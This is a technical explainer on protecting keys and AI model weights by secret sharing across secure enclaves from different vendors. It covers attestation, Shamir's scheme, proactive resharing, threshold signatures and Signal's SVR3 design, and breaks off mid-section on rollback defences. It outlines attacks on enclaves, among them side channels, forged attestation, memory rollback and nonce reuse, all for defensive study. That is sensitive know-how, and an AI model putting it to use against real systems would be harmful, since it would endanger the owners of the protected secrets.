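# Splitting Keys and Model Weights Across Secure Enclaves from Different Vendors

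## What enclaves and secret sharing do, and why one vendor is a risk

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several virtual machines) and even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. Enclaves let a company process sensitive data on rented servers, and let an AI developer run a model there without handing over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

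That protection depends on the company that designed the enclave. A flaw in Intel's design, or an order that forces Intel to cooperate, can expose secrets in Intel enclaves everywhere. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, can remove the dependence on any single company. An operator splits a key, or the weights themselves, into pieces that are useless alone and places them in enclaves from different vendors or run by different operators. An attacker then has to break into several enclaves. How much safety this adds depends on whether the enclaves can fail together.

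### What an enclave protects

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines an enclave as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot view or change data in use, or change the running code. These parties include other programs, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

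Enclaves protect data mainly through isolation and encryption. Inside the processor, isolation blocks other software from reading the enclave's data, whatever that software's privileges. Encryption protects the data when it is stored outside the processor, on ordinary memory chips. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, the program works on the decrypted data, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back.

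Secrets can leak even when both mechanisms work. The consortium gives the example of a routine that multiplies points on an elliptic curve, a common step in public-key cryptography. The routine goes through a secret number one bit at a time, doubling for a 0 and doubling then adding for a 1. Someone who measures the processor's power use may be able to tell the two patterns apart and recover the whole number, even though the data in memory stays encrypted. Security researchers call this a side channel, and attackers can exploit some side channels using only software that measures timing.

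Sources disagree about whether enclaves are meant to resist physical attacks. The consortium counts "basic" attacks, such as monitoring the wires between processor and memory, as in scope, and excludes only long or invasive work such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. ANSSI reports that the chip vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Buyers can easily miss this exclusion. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, repeats a digital-asset custodian's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the vendors do not promise.

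ANSSI concludes that enclaves add a useful layer of defence but cannot protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It adds that attackers have regularly got around these protections in the ten years since they appeared.

### How a remote party checks an enclave

Memory encryption does not prove to a remote user that a program is running in an enclave. The server's owner could run it in ordinary memory and claim otherwise. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code in the enclave, the platform it runs on and the platform's patch level. The hardware signs the statement with a private attestation key, which the vendor certifies through a chain of certificates that ends at the vendor's root key.

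*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual names for the participants. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending a secret. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party. Details vary by product, but a typical exchange runs as follows.

1. As the enclave loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. This hash is the measurement.
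2. The verifier sends the enclave a nonce, a random number it has never used before, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and asks for a statement. The statement contains the measurement, the details of the platform, the nonce and the enclave's public key. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, a guide for people who build their own verifiers, lists optional fields for the last two.
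4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the vendor's root key.
5. The verifier compares the contents with its own policy: the expected measurement, the right nonce, recent enough firmware. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, add a check that the platform is not in a debugging state, which could expose protected memory.
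6. If everything matches, the relying party encrypts the secret with the enclave's public key, and only that enclave can open it.

Secrets have to be delivered to an enclave after its program starts. ANSSI explains that the program image is not encrypted before it runs, so an attacker could read any secret stored in it. Operators therefore use a key broker, a service that releases a key only after checking attestation evidence against a policy.

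Even a valid statement may not cover all the code an enclave runs, because the measurement includes only what the hardware loaded at the start and a program can add more later. ANSSI found that no cloud provider's confidential virtual machines (enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine) let a customer check the full chain of software, partly because the provider supplies the first code that runs.

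The statement also may not reveal who has custody of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves, treats custody as a separate layer on top of isolation and attestation. According to the essay, a statement from an Intel server at the hosting company OVH is currently indistinguishable from one produced in an attacker's garage.

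### The main products

Each chipmaker has its own architecture, isolation guarantees and attestation procedure (Christer and Rezabek, 2024, *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*). Six products matter most for splitting secrets.

| Product | What it isolates | Who stands behind its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | The sensitive part of one program | Intel, which certifies a key in the processor |
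| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel, which certifies a key in the processor |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD, which certifies a key in the processor |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | An authorised endorser, such as the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for a key on the chip |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate environment created from a rented AWS server | AWS, through its own certificate authority |
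| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | Data and computation on a graphics processor | NVIDIA, which certifies a key in the GPU |

SGX is the oldest of these in wide commercial use. It keeps the trusted part of a program small, which makes it easier to review, but developers have to divide their software in two to use it. Confidential virtual machines run existing software without changes, but they put much more code inside the protected area. ANSSI expects most future development to go into them. Large AI models also need a protected GPU, because protecting the CPU alone does not protect weights in GPU memory.

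AWS Nitro Enclaves get their assurance from a different source than the other enclaves in the table. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. With Nitro, AWS both runs and secures the chip. Automata's *AWS Nitro Enclaves* describes an environment with no persistent storage and no outside network of its own, connected to its parent server by one local channel. According to AWS, the root of trust is the Nitro Hypervisor, which is AWS software, and AWS's certificate authority signs the evidence.

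The Ritual essay goes further and argues that Nitro is not a hardware enclave at all, because it lacks memory encryption, and that it offers no help against an AWS insider with physical access. The essay does acknowledge one advantage: only AWS can issue a Nitro statement, so the statement also shows that the machine belongs to AWS. Nitro is useful in a design that splits secrets because it does not depend on Intel's or AMD's attestation keys, although it depends entirely on AWS.

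### One key in one vendor's enclave

Birkholz and colleagues list protecting machine-learning models among the standard uses of attestation. A manufacturer ships an encrypted model, and a service releases the decryption key to a device only after checking the device's attestation evidence. An AI lab can do the same on rented servers.

Suppose a lab stores its encrypted weights in a cloud and keeps the decryption key in a key broker. The broker and the servers that run the model are all Intel TDX virtual machines. Someone discovers a flaw that lets whoever controls the host read TDX memory. An attacker who has taken over the broker's host copies the key, downloads the encrypted files and decrypts them elsewhere. The lab's attestation checks still pass, because no policy can exclude a flaw that nobody has reported. Intel may later patch the flaw, and the lab may change its key, but the attacker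 already has the weights.

According to the Ritual essay, researchers showed in 2025 that physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment were enough to extract signing keys from Intel's attestation chain and forge statements that pass the standard check. The attacker could do this with their own server, so they may not need to touch the lab's. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel platform would then send the key to the attacker's unprotected server. Accepting requests only from a list of specific machines would block this attack, but not the one through the memory flaw.

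More enclaves would not help the lab if each held a copy of the key. The same essay distinguishes integrity from confidentiality. If ten operators run the same computation, one honest operator can notice that the results differ, so each added operator makes cheating harder. If ten operators hold the same secret, an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest of them. *Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for managing a group of enclaves of different makes, likewise argues that if every enclave stores the whole secret, using different vendors only increases the number of ways to steal it.

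### Splitting the secret instead

Secret sharing turns that variety into an advantage. A program divides the key into shares, pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and gives each holder one. The threshold fixes how many holders must cooperate. A threshold of t of n means that n shares exist, that any t+1 of them rebuild or use the secret, and that t or fewer reveal nothing. So t counts the shares that can leak safely. (Many commercial products count the shares needed instead, so what they call "2-of-3" is a threshold of 1 of 3 in this notation.)

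The lab could split the key into three shares, any two of which can reconstruct it, and place one in an Intel enclave, one in an AMD enclave at a different cloud and one in a Nitro enclave. The memory flaw in TDX would then give an attacker only one share, which carries no information about the key. If one cloud went offline, the other two shares would still be enough to start the model. Requiring all three shares would force an attacker to break all three enclaves, but any single outage would then lock the lab out of its own weights.

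The number of shares matters only if they sit in different trust domains. A trust domain is a group of machines that a designer assumes will fail together, such as one vendor's enclaves in one cloud. (Intel also uses the term for a single TDX virtual machine.) The boundaries depend on the attacker. Intel servers in two clouds have different operators but share any flaw in Intel's design. If an Intel server and an AMD server are in the same building, the same people have physical access to both, even though the designs differ.

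Xu and colleagues' central, explicit assumption is that different kinds of enclave require different exploits, and that no attacker breaks more than t enclaves at one time. They support it with a history of attacks in which Intel SGX and AMD SEV fell to different weaknesses. But Schneier quotes a report of a single 2025 attack that defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

A split secret also needs protection while it is in use. If the three holders send their shares to one enclave, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights, a flaw in that enclave again exposes both. The holders can instead compute jointly on their shares without ever assembling the secret, but this takes more time and network traffic.

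### The adversaries

ANSSI sorts attackers into other customers on the same server, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. A slightly different list is more useful for split designs, because adding a second chip vendor stops different attackers than adding a second operator does.

- An outside hacker works through software, by breaking in over the network or renting a virtual machine on the same server. This is the attacker against whom a single enclave does best. Side channels remain, and so do ordinary bugs in the program inside the enclave.
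- An insider at the deployer, the organisation that runs the model, may have no need to attack hardware. An employee who can add a new measurement to the key broker's policy can have a genuine enclave run malicious code and receive the key. Shares in three vendors' enclaves do not help if one administrator controls the policy for all three.
- A cloud operator with physical access can attach equipment to a server's memory and has unlimited time to do it. If all the shares sit with that operator, a mix of chips slows it down but leaves every share within reach.
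- A chip vendor can certify a false attestation key or sign harmful firmware for its own products. ANSSI notes that enclave security assumes an honest manufacturer, so no single-vendor design addresses this case.
- A state can compel any of the others, possibly in secret. The Ritual essay gives the example of the US national security letter, a demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer. Against a state, two vendors or two clouds under the same government may belong to one trust domain. Moving some operators abroad is not enough either if each of them holds the whole secret, since the state then needs only the one within its reach.

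## Splitting a key into shares and refreshing them

The usual way to split a key is a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t+1 points determine a polynomial of degree t. The key becomes one point on such a curve, and each enclave receives a different point on the same curve.

### Shamir's scheme

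To split a secret s with a threshold of t of n, a dealer chooses a prime number p larger than both s and n. The dealer then draws t random numbers, a₁ to aₜ, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜxᵗ (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

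Any t+1 holders can compute the secret from their shares by Lagrange interpolation:

s = Σ λᵢ · f(i) (mod p), where λᵢ = Π j / (j − i)

The sum runs over the holders who take part, and the product for each holder i runs over the other participants j. The multipliers λᵢ depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

With p = 17, a secret of 7, a threshold of t = 2 and random coefficients 3 and 5, the polynomial is 7 + 3x + 5x². Holder 1 receives 15, holder 2 receives 33 mod 17 = 16, and holder 3 receives 61 mod 17 = 10. The multipliers for these three holders are 3, −3 and 1, so they recover the secret by computing 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. A fourth holder would receive 14 and a fifth 11, and any three of the five could recover the secret.

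Two shares reveal nothing about s. Someone who holds 15 and 16 can reduce the formula to s = f(3) − 3, but f(3) is equally likely to be any of the 17 values, so s is too, and more computing power does not help. Real systems use the same arithmetic with much larger primes, often around 256 bits long.

Shamir's basic scheme does not detect a false share. If holder 3 submits 11 instead of 10, the formula returns 8 with no sign of an error. In Feldman's verifiable secret sharing, a common remedy, the dealer multiplies the secret and each coefficient by G, a public point on an elliptic curve, and publishes the results. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse this multiplication. Anyone can then test holder 3's share by checking that f(3)·G equals s·G + 3·(a₁·G) + 9·(a₂·G). Xu and colleagues use Feldman's method in Teedao, their system for managing enclaves of different makes.

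### Refreshing the shares

Proactive resharing replaces every share without changing the secret. The holders add a second random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, so f(0) stays the same while the other points on the curve move. In the example, they could add 4x + 2x².

| Holder | Old share | Added amount | New share (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

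The new shares give 3·4 − 3·15 + 6 = −27, which is 7 modulo 17.

Suppose an attacker stole holder 1's share before the refresh and the other two afterwards. The attacker has 15, 15 and 6, and the formula gives 3·15 − 3·15 + 6 = 6, which is wrong. The stolen share lacks the amount that the refresh added to it, which the attacker does not know and, with a prime of realistic size, could not feasibly guess.

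However, old shares can still be combined with each other to recover the key, so 15, 16 and 10 give 7 even after many refreshes. Each holder therefore has to erase its old share, including any backup copies. If an attacker collects more than t shares from the same period, refreshing no longer protects the key, and the owner has to create a new one and re-encrypt the data.

If one machine chose the added polynomial, it could undo the refresh, so each holder draws its own random polynomial whose value at zero is zero and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds the points it receives to its old share.

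### The mobile adversary

Refreshing is meant to stop what cryptographers call a mobile adversary, an attacker who controls at most t holders at any one time but can move from one to another. With enclaves, this attacker would break one type, lose access when the vendor patches it, and then break the next.

The AI lab keeps shares of its key in an Intel, an AMD and a Nitro enclave, and any two shares can rebuild the key. An attacker could exploit a flaw in Intel TDX in March and copy the Intel share. Intel fixes the flaw in April, but in October the attacker breaks into the AMD enclave and copies that share too. The attacker can now rebuild the key, even though no two enclaves were ever vulnerable at the same time. If the lab had refreshed its shares in May, the attacker would have one old share and one new one, which can't be combined to rebuild the key.

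The lab has to refresh the shares after it fixes one flaw and before the next one opens. A refresh in March, while the TDX flaw was still open, would only have given the attacker a newer Intel share. If two flaws are open at once, no schedule helps. Signal's key recovery system depends on the same timing. In *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, Connell, Fang and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to exploit flaws in more than t trust domains between two rekeyings.

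Defenders rarely know when a vulnerability first appeared, so Xu and colleagues aim to react quickly once a vendor discloses it. Their system reshares the key whenever the group of enclaves changes, such as when it removes a vulnerable one, and can also refresh the shares on a schedule.

Resharing takes little time. In tests by Xu and colleagues with 1,000 stored secrets, it took about 2.4 seconds among four TDX nodes and about 36 seconds among 31. The original COBRA, the resharing scheme they adapted, took about 32 seconds among 31 nodes without enclaves. All these tests ran on a network with round trips under 0.1 milliseconds. Enclaves in different clouds would need longer, but even an hour would be short compared with the months that can separate two flaws, so an operator can refresh daily. A flaw that stays secret is a harder problem, because the attacker can use it to read every new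 share.

### Using a key without assembling it

An attacker who breaks an enclave while it rebuilds the key can copy it and use it indefinitely. A threshold key avoids this, because the holders sign or decrypt with their shares and never bring them together.

The key should not exist in one place at the start either, so the holders create it jointly through distributed key generation. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple version for the case where all the chips must take part. With three chips, it works as follows.

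1. Each chip draws a random number xᵢ, keeps it secret and computes the point Yᵢ = xᵢ·G.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of Yᵢ, which commits it to that value without revealing it.
3. Once every chip has all the hashes, the chips reveal their points and check them against the hashes.
4. Everyone adds up the points. The sum, Y, is the public key.

The matching private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and no chip ever computes it. Without the hashes, a malicious third chip could wait for Y₁ and Y₂ and then announce z·G − Y₁ − Y₂ as its own point. The public key would then be z·G, and the chip would hold the whole private key, z.

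Enclaves can run such a protocol over channels they tie to their attestation statements. Haller, Leinweber and colleagues (2026) add in *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* that the participants must first agree on exactly one enclave for each participant. Otherwise a participant could present several enclaves and collect several shares.

Mavroudis and colleagues use the ElGamal scheme for joint decryption. To encrypt a message M, represented as a point on the curve, a sender picks a random r and sends r·G and M + r·Y. Each chip multiplies r·G by its own share xᵢ and returns the result. The requester adds the three results to get r·Y, then subtracts this from M + r·Y to recover M. The shares never leave the chips. The same method works with Shamir shares if the requester multiplies each result by its λᵢ before adding them. The requester still receives all of M, which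 matters if M is itself the key to a large file.

Joint signing works similarly with Schnorr signatures, which have the form r − x·e, where x is the private key, r is a random number used only once and e is a hash that depends on the message. Each holder computes this expression with its own pieces of r and x, and the results add up to an ordinary signature. The best-known scheme of this kind is FROST, which *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) treats as the benchmark for threshold Schnorr signatures. In the first round, the signers exchange commitments to their random numbers, and in the second they return their parts of the signature. *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023) describes how signers can prepare the first round in advance, so that each signature takes only one round.

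Signing with threshold BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) requires no random number. Each holder multiplies a point derived from the message by its share, and anyone can combine t+1 of the results. *tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the US standards body NIST, states that the holders do not need to interact and that the output passes the standard check for a BLS signature. The drawback is slower verification. Haller and colleagues put the time to check one holder's contribution at about 4.5 milliseconds on the type of curve BLS needs, compared with less than 0.05 milliseconds for a conventional signature.

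A threshold key prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that malware on an authorised computer can still request signatures. The owner can stop this by withdrawing the computer's access, which would not stop a thief who already had a copy of the key. Each holder can also keep its own log of requests.

Haller and colleagues measured how much this protection slows the software. They built one version in which every enclave stores the whole key and uses it once t+1 participants approve, and another in which each enclave stores only its share. They ran both in SGX and compared them with standard threshold schemes that do not use enclaves. For signatures, the whole-key version was 20.7 to 27.5 times faster than the standard scheme, and the split version was 2.2 to 4 times faster. For decryption, the speedups were similar, at 1.4 to 2.2 times for the whole-key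 version and 1.2 to 2.5 times for the split version.

The whole-key version may appeal to a service that signs heavily, but a lab that mainly needs to decrypt would make its key only as secure as the weakest enclave for almost no gain. The split version is vulnerable to loss of availability, because a broken enclave can attest to a wrong partial result, and the participants then have to try different combinations to find the faulty enclave. With seven participants and t = 3 there are at most 35 combinations, but the number grows very quickly in larger groups.

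### What joint operations cost

Splitting keys across hardware from different makers predates enclaves in the cloud. Mavroudis and colleagues built a device called Myst to deal with chips that contain a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing error. Its board carried 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, and each group combined chips from different manufacturers. All three chips in a group had to take part in every operation, so the key stayed safe as long as one was sound.

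Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and increasing the group from one chip to ten added less than 1%, because the chips work in parallel. Signing took 517 milliseconds regardless of group size, after a 169-millisecond preparatory step that the device could run in advance. Only key generation slowed noticeably as groups grew, by about 90 milliseconds for each extra chip. With all 40 groups running, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

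For several groups to serve the same key, one group has to pass it to another. Every chip splits its share into random pieces, one for each member of the new group, and each new member adds up the pieces it receives. The new group ends up with fresh shares of the same key. If each chip instead handed its whole share to one chip in the new group, malicious chips from both groups could pool their shares and recover the key. A set of enclaves can also use this splitting method to hand a key to its replacements.

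Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the security of a group of k chips as 1 − pᵏ, where p is the chance that any one chip is bad. If p is 10%, the chance that all three chips in a group are bad is 0.1%. This formula holds only if chips go bad independently. Add a 1% chance of one event that compromises all three, and the total risk rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Myst's chips could fail together because they all run the same software, which its designers assume to be sound. If a single company designed all the chips, the system would protect only against tampering at the factory.

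Availability is weaker still. Since every group contains the same three makes, one malicious manufacturer could shut down all 40 groups.

Server processors are much faster than smartcards. *Multilayer Environment and Toolchain for Holistic NetwOrk Design and Analysis* reports that for a key split among three holders, two of whom sign, FROST key generation takes about 2 milliseconds and a signature about 0.5 milliseconds, not counting network communication.

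 The same 2023 work also timed complete signing requests over a network, with and without enclaves.

Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *RSS*, ran a fuller test inside current enclaves. Their service generates shares and signs inside AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX machines, on local servers and in Google's cloud. It supports FROST, threshold BLS and a threshold version of ECDSA, another widely used signature scheme. With 40 participants, key generation finished within seconds and signing took tens of milliseconds. BLS took about twice as long as FROST. The enclaves added little overhead beyond that of the protocol and the network.

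These figures show that threshold signing in enclaves is fast enough for many services, but they come from tests under favourable conditions. The 40 participants shared four machines, so an attacker who broke one machine could have taken several shares at once. Rezabek and colleagues also assumed that every participant behaved correctly. They did not test a complete process for delivering secrets after attestation, or protection against rollback, in which an attacker restores an enclave's saved data to an older version.

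Rollback is dangerous for Schnorr-type signatures because it can make a holder use the same random number twice. Suppose a Myst chip with share x produces r − x·e₁ for one message and r − x·e₂ for another. Subtracting the second from the first leaves x·(e₂ − e₁), and since the hashes e₁ and e₂ are public, anyone who sees both results can calculate x. Myst's chips therefore refuse to reuse a request number. An enclave that keeps its record of used numbers in outside storage needs a way to tell whether that record is current. BLS avoids this danger because its signatures use no random number.

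### A committee that changes its members

Teedao combines joint computation with regular resharing to support services that have to run for years. Xu and colleagues organise the enclaves into a committee of n = 3t + 1 nodes. The nodes use HotStuff, a protocol that lets them agree on one sequence of decisions even if up to t of them misbehave. They vote to add or remove members based on attestation evidence and vendors' lists of vulnerable versions. After each change, the committee reshares its secrets with an adapted version of COBRA. When an enclave returns after a patch, the others help it obtain a new share without anyone reconstructing the secret.

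The prototype ran on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a confidential virtual machine technology from the chipmaker Hygon. A mixed committee of seven nodes took about 5.5 seconds to reshare 1,000 secrets, compared with 4.2 seconds for seven TDX nodes. The mixed committee took 2.6 seconds to restore a returning member and handled about 20,700 write requests a second. Slower enclaves hold back the faster ones, but mixing types adds little overhead.

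In the mixed committees that Xu and colleagues tested, TDX alone had enough nodes to rebuild every secret. Those committees therefore do not meet the researchers' description of the system as "tolerating full compromise of any TEE type and its host".

| Committee | t | Shares needed to rebuild a secret | TDX nodes | Intel nodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 nodes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

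These committees would keep their secrets if only SGX or only Hygon CSV failed. A flaw that compromised all the TDX nodes would expose those secrets. It would also give the attacker more nodes than HotStuff can tolerate, so membership votes would no longer be reliable.

Rearranging the nodes does not solve the problem. The committee needs 3t+1 members, so with three enclave types, at least one type must always hold at least t+1 shares. Xu and colleagues define an "implementation" as a specific version of an enclave type, so a committee could in principle mix versions of TDX and hope that a flaw affects only some of them. However, their TDX nodes all used the same generation of Intel processor.

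The shares are more concentrated when counted by vendor instead of by product. SGX and TDX have different designs, and some software flaws affect only one of them, but an order to Intel could affect both, as could some physical attacks. The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes one that works against both. Counted as a single trust domain, Intel held three of the four shares in the smaller committee and five of the seven in the larger.

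A committee of four could meet the stated goal with one node from each of four independent vendors. Three vendors are enough if the share holders do not have to run a consensus protocol. In Signal's system, for example, three kinds of enclave each hold one share, and an attacker needs all three shares.

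## Signal's key recovery across three kinds of enclave

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, designed Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) to protect its users' keys with Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and Nitro Enclaves in AWS. Connell and colleagues, some of whom work at Signal, published the design in 2024 and described SVR3 as the first deployed system of its kind. Signal removed support for it from its client software in early 2025.

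Signal cannot read its users' data, so a user who loses a phone also loses the keys to their settings, contacts and group memberships. SVR3 is meant to let the user recover these keys with a short PIN, without letting Signal's staff do the same.

### The versions that relied on SGX

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values. If a PIN alone protected the data, an attacker with the encrypted files could try every value within seconds or minutes, according to *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020). The system therefore has to limit the number of guesses, even for whoever runs the servers. The first version of Secure Value Recovery, SVR1, did this with SGX enclaves, which the essay describes as "a computer that even Signal can't hack".

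Signal later retired SVR1. It archived the code in October 2023, according to the repository page for its *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)*. The replacement, SVR2, still runs only on SGX. Signal switched to adopt Intel's newer attestation system, to recover more easily from crashes and to use newer processors with hundreds of gigabytes of enclave memory. These processors also encrypt memory differently, in a way that stops someone with physical access from reading the data but not from replacing it with an older copy.

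Connell and colleagues identify three weaknesses in such systems:

- Every user's key depends on one type of hardware. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have the same weakness in their own key recovery systems.
- The hardware usually handles the PIN or something derived from it. Whoever breaks the hardware can learn the PIN, and many people use the same PIN elsewhere.
- SVR1 copied its data between servers with a standard protocol called Raft. An attacker with physical access to one server could, in principle, restore an older record and erase the guesses already made.

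Running SVR2 in three clouds would not have solved the second problem. An attacker who broke into one cloud would learn the PIN and could then use it to recover the key from the other two.

### Three trust domains

SVR3 treats each pairing of a cloud and an enclave type as one trust domain. It uses three domains (n = 3) and tolerates the compromise of two (t = 2), so an attacker must compromise all three to bypass the limit on guesses.

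Signal runs the software in all three, because Connell and colleagues considered it difficult and expensive to find reliable outside organisations to share the work. Signal's own administrators are therefore a possible threat, so each Signal app contains a list of the enclave measurements, platform versions and settings it accepts, and disconnects from any server that does not match. The source code is public, so outsiders can check what code those measurements represent.

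Two of the three domains, SGX and Nitro, depended on Intel chips in June 2024, because the Nitro enclaves ran on AWS's m5 servers, which use Intel processors. A flaw or backdoor in the processor cores could have affected both, though a flaw in SGX itself would not necessarily have affected Nitro, which gives each enclave dedicated cores. Connell and colleagues were considering moving the Nitro enclaves to AWS's own Graviton processors.

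The AMD enclaves also moved. An update to Signal's client library dropped support for them on Azure, where the SGX enclaves were, and added it on Google's cloud. Keeping both kinds of enclave on Azure would have given Microsoft physical access to two of the three domains.

### Storing and recovering a key

SVR3 uses password-protected secret sharing, which lets a user recover a split secret with a password without the servers ever receiving that password in readable form. The technique relies on an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF).

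A pseudorandom function takes an input and a secret key k. It always gives the same output for the same input, but the outputs look random to anyone who does not know k. In the oblivious version, a client supplies the input and a server supplies k. The client learns the output, and the server learns neither the input nor the output.

In the client code from Signal's *SVR* repository, a phone logs in to Signal's authentication server and opens an attested channel to one enclave in each domain before it stores a secret.

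1. For each domain, the phone combines the PIN with the domain's identifier and hashes the result to a point P on an elliptic curve.
2. The phone picks a random number b and sends the enclave b·P, along with u, the number of uses it will allow.
3. The enclave creates a new key k for this user and returns k·b·P.
4. The phone cancels out b to get k·P, then hashes this into a random-looking string called a mask.
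5. The phone splits the secret into three shares. Two are random strings, and the third is the secret combined with both of them by XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.
6. The phone hides each share by combining it with that domain's mask, again by XOR.

Because b is random, b·P reveals nothing about the PIN to the enclave. The enclave stores only k and a count of uses. Each enclave holds a key that helps to unlock one share, rather than the share itself, which exists outside the enclave in masked form.

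A toy example with a four-bit secret, 1011, shows how the masks work.

| Domain | Share | Mask from the correct PIN | Masked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 0110 | 1010 | 1100 |
| SEV-SNP | 1100 | 0111 | 1011 |
| Nitro | 0001 | 0011 | 0010 |

To recover the secret, a new phone has each enclave evaluate the function again on the PIN the user types. The correct PIN produces the same three masks. Applying each mask again removes it, leaving the shares 0110, 1100 and 0001. Combining these gives 1011. A wrong PIN produces different masks and a meaningless result.

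The phone can tell the difference because it also created a commitment when it stored the secret. This is a hash of the PIN, the shares, the masked shares and a value derived from the secret. If the recovered values do not produce the same hash, the phone reports a failure.

Nothing the enclaves receive shows whether a guess was right, so they count every request and delete k after u uses. A successful recovery also uses up an attempt, but the phone can store the secret again with new keys and a new count.

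Several password-protected schemes exist. Connell and colleagues chose one by Stanislaw Jarecki and others, mainly because it does not require the domains to communicate. A competing scheme requires less computation, but its servers have to be set up together, so a security update to one domain could have forced Signal to redeploy all three.

### How many guesses an attacker gets

Each of the n domains answers at most u requests, so together they provide at most nu answers. Testing one PIN takes answers from t+1 domains. The number of PINs an attacker can test is therefore at most

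⌊nu / (t+1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For SVR3, with n = 3 and t = 2, this is ⌊3u/3⌋ = u. If u were 10 and the user had chosen a four-digit PIN at random, the attacker would have a 0.1% chance of success. People who choose common PINs are at greater risk. The attacker also gets another u guesses each time the phone stores the secret again.

Connell and colleagues apply this bound to an attacker who controls up to t domains, but their proof counts only nu answers in total, as if compromised domains still enforced the limit. An attacker who has stolen a domain's key k can use it to compute any number of answers.

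If an attacker controls c domains, each guess requires t+1−c answers from the n−c domains that remain secure, so the bound becomes ⌊(n−c)u / (t+1−c)⌋. For SVR3 this is still u, whether the attacker controls no domains, one or two, because every secure domain has to answer each guess and stops after u. In a system where any two of three domains could recover the secret, an attacker who controlled one domain would get 2u guesses instead of the 1.5u that the original formula gives.

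If all three domains are compromised, an attacker with all three keys and the masked shares can test PINs without limit on their own computer, using the commitment to recognise the right one. The attacker has to repeat this search for each user, but with only 10,000 possible PINs, each search would take little time. A long random passphrase would still protect its owner.

Signal accepts that an outage in any one domain stops recovery, and says it would "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid leaking one. The effect on users is usually mild, because phones keep a local copy of the secret and can store it again on new servers. Users would lose data only if they lost their phones around the time of the failure, before storing a new copy.

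### Protecting the guess count from rollback

A rollback would reset an enclave's guess count and let an attacker keep guessing. SVR3 keeps all its data in enclave memory, so an administrator has no saved file to replace with an older one. The data takes up about 185 bytes per user on each server, so 500 million users would need about 93 gigabytes per server.

A server loses everything when it restarts, so each domain keeps copies on several servers, seven in the production design, and uses Raft to keep them consistent. In Raft, one server acts as leader and adds each request to a numbered log. The other servers copy the log, and the leader commits an entry once a quorum, normally a majority, has copied it.

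Standard Raft is designed for servers that may crash but never return to an earlier state. An attacker could use an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module, to restore the leader's memory to its state before a guess. The leader would then write a new guess over the old one in the log. The other servers would accept it, because they check an entry's position and the leader's term of office but not the entry's contents. Connell and colleagues made three changes to prevent this.

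The log entries form a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If a leader has lost part of its history, its hashes no longer match those on the other servers, which reject its entries.

**Larger quorums.** An attacker could still roll back one server and force an election among servers that never saw the latest guess. The modified protocol therefore requires any two quorums to share more than s servers, where s is the number of rolled-back servers it must tolerate. With m servers in total, a quorum needs ⌊(m+s)/2⌋ + 1, which is 5 when m = 7 and s = 2. Any two quorums then share at least three servers, and since at most two are rolled back, at least one of the shared servers still has the correct record.

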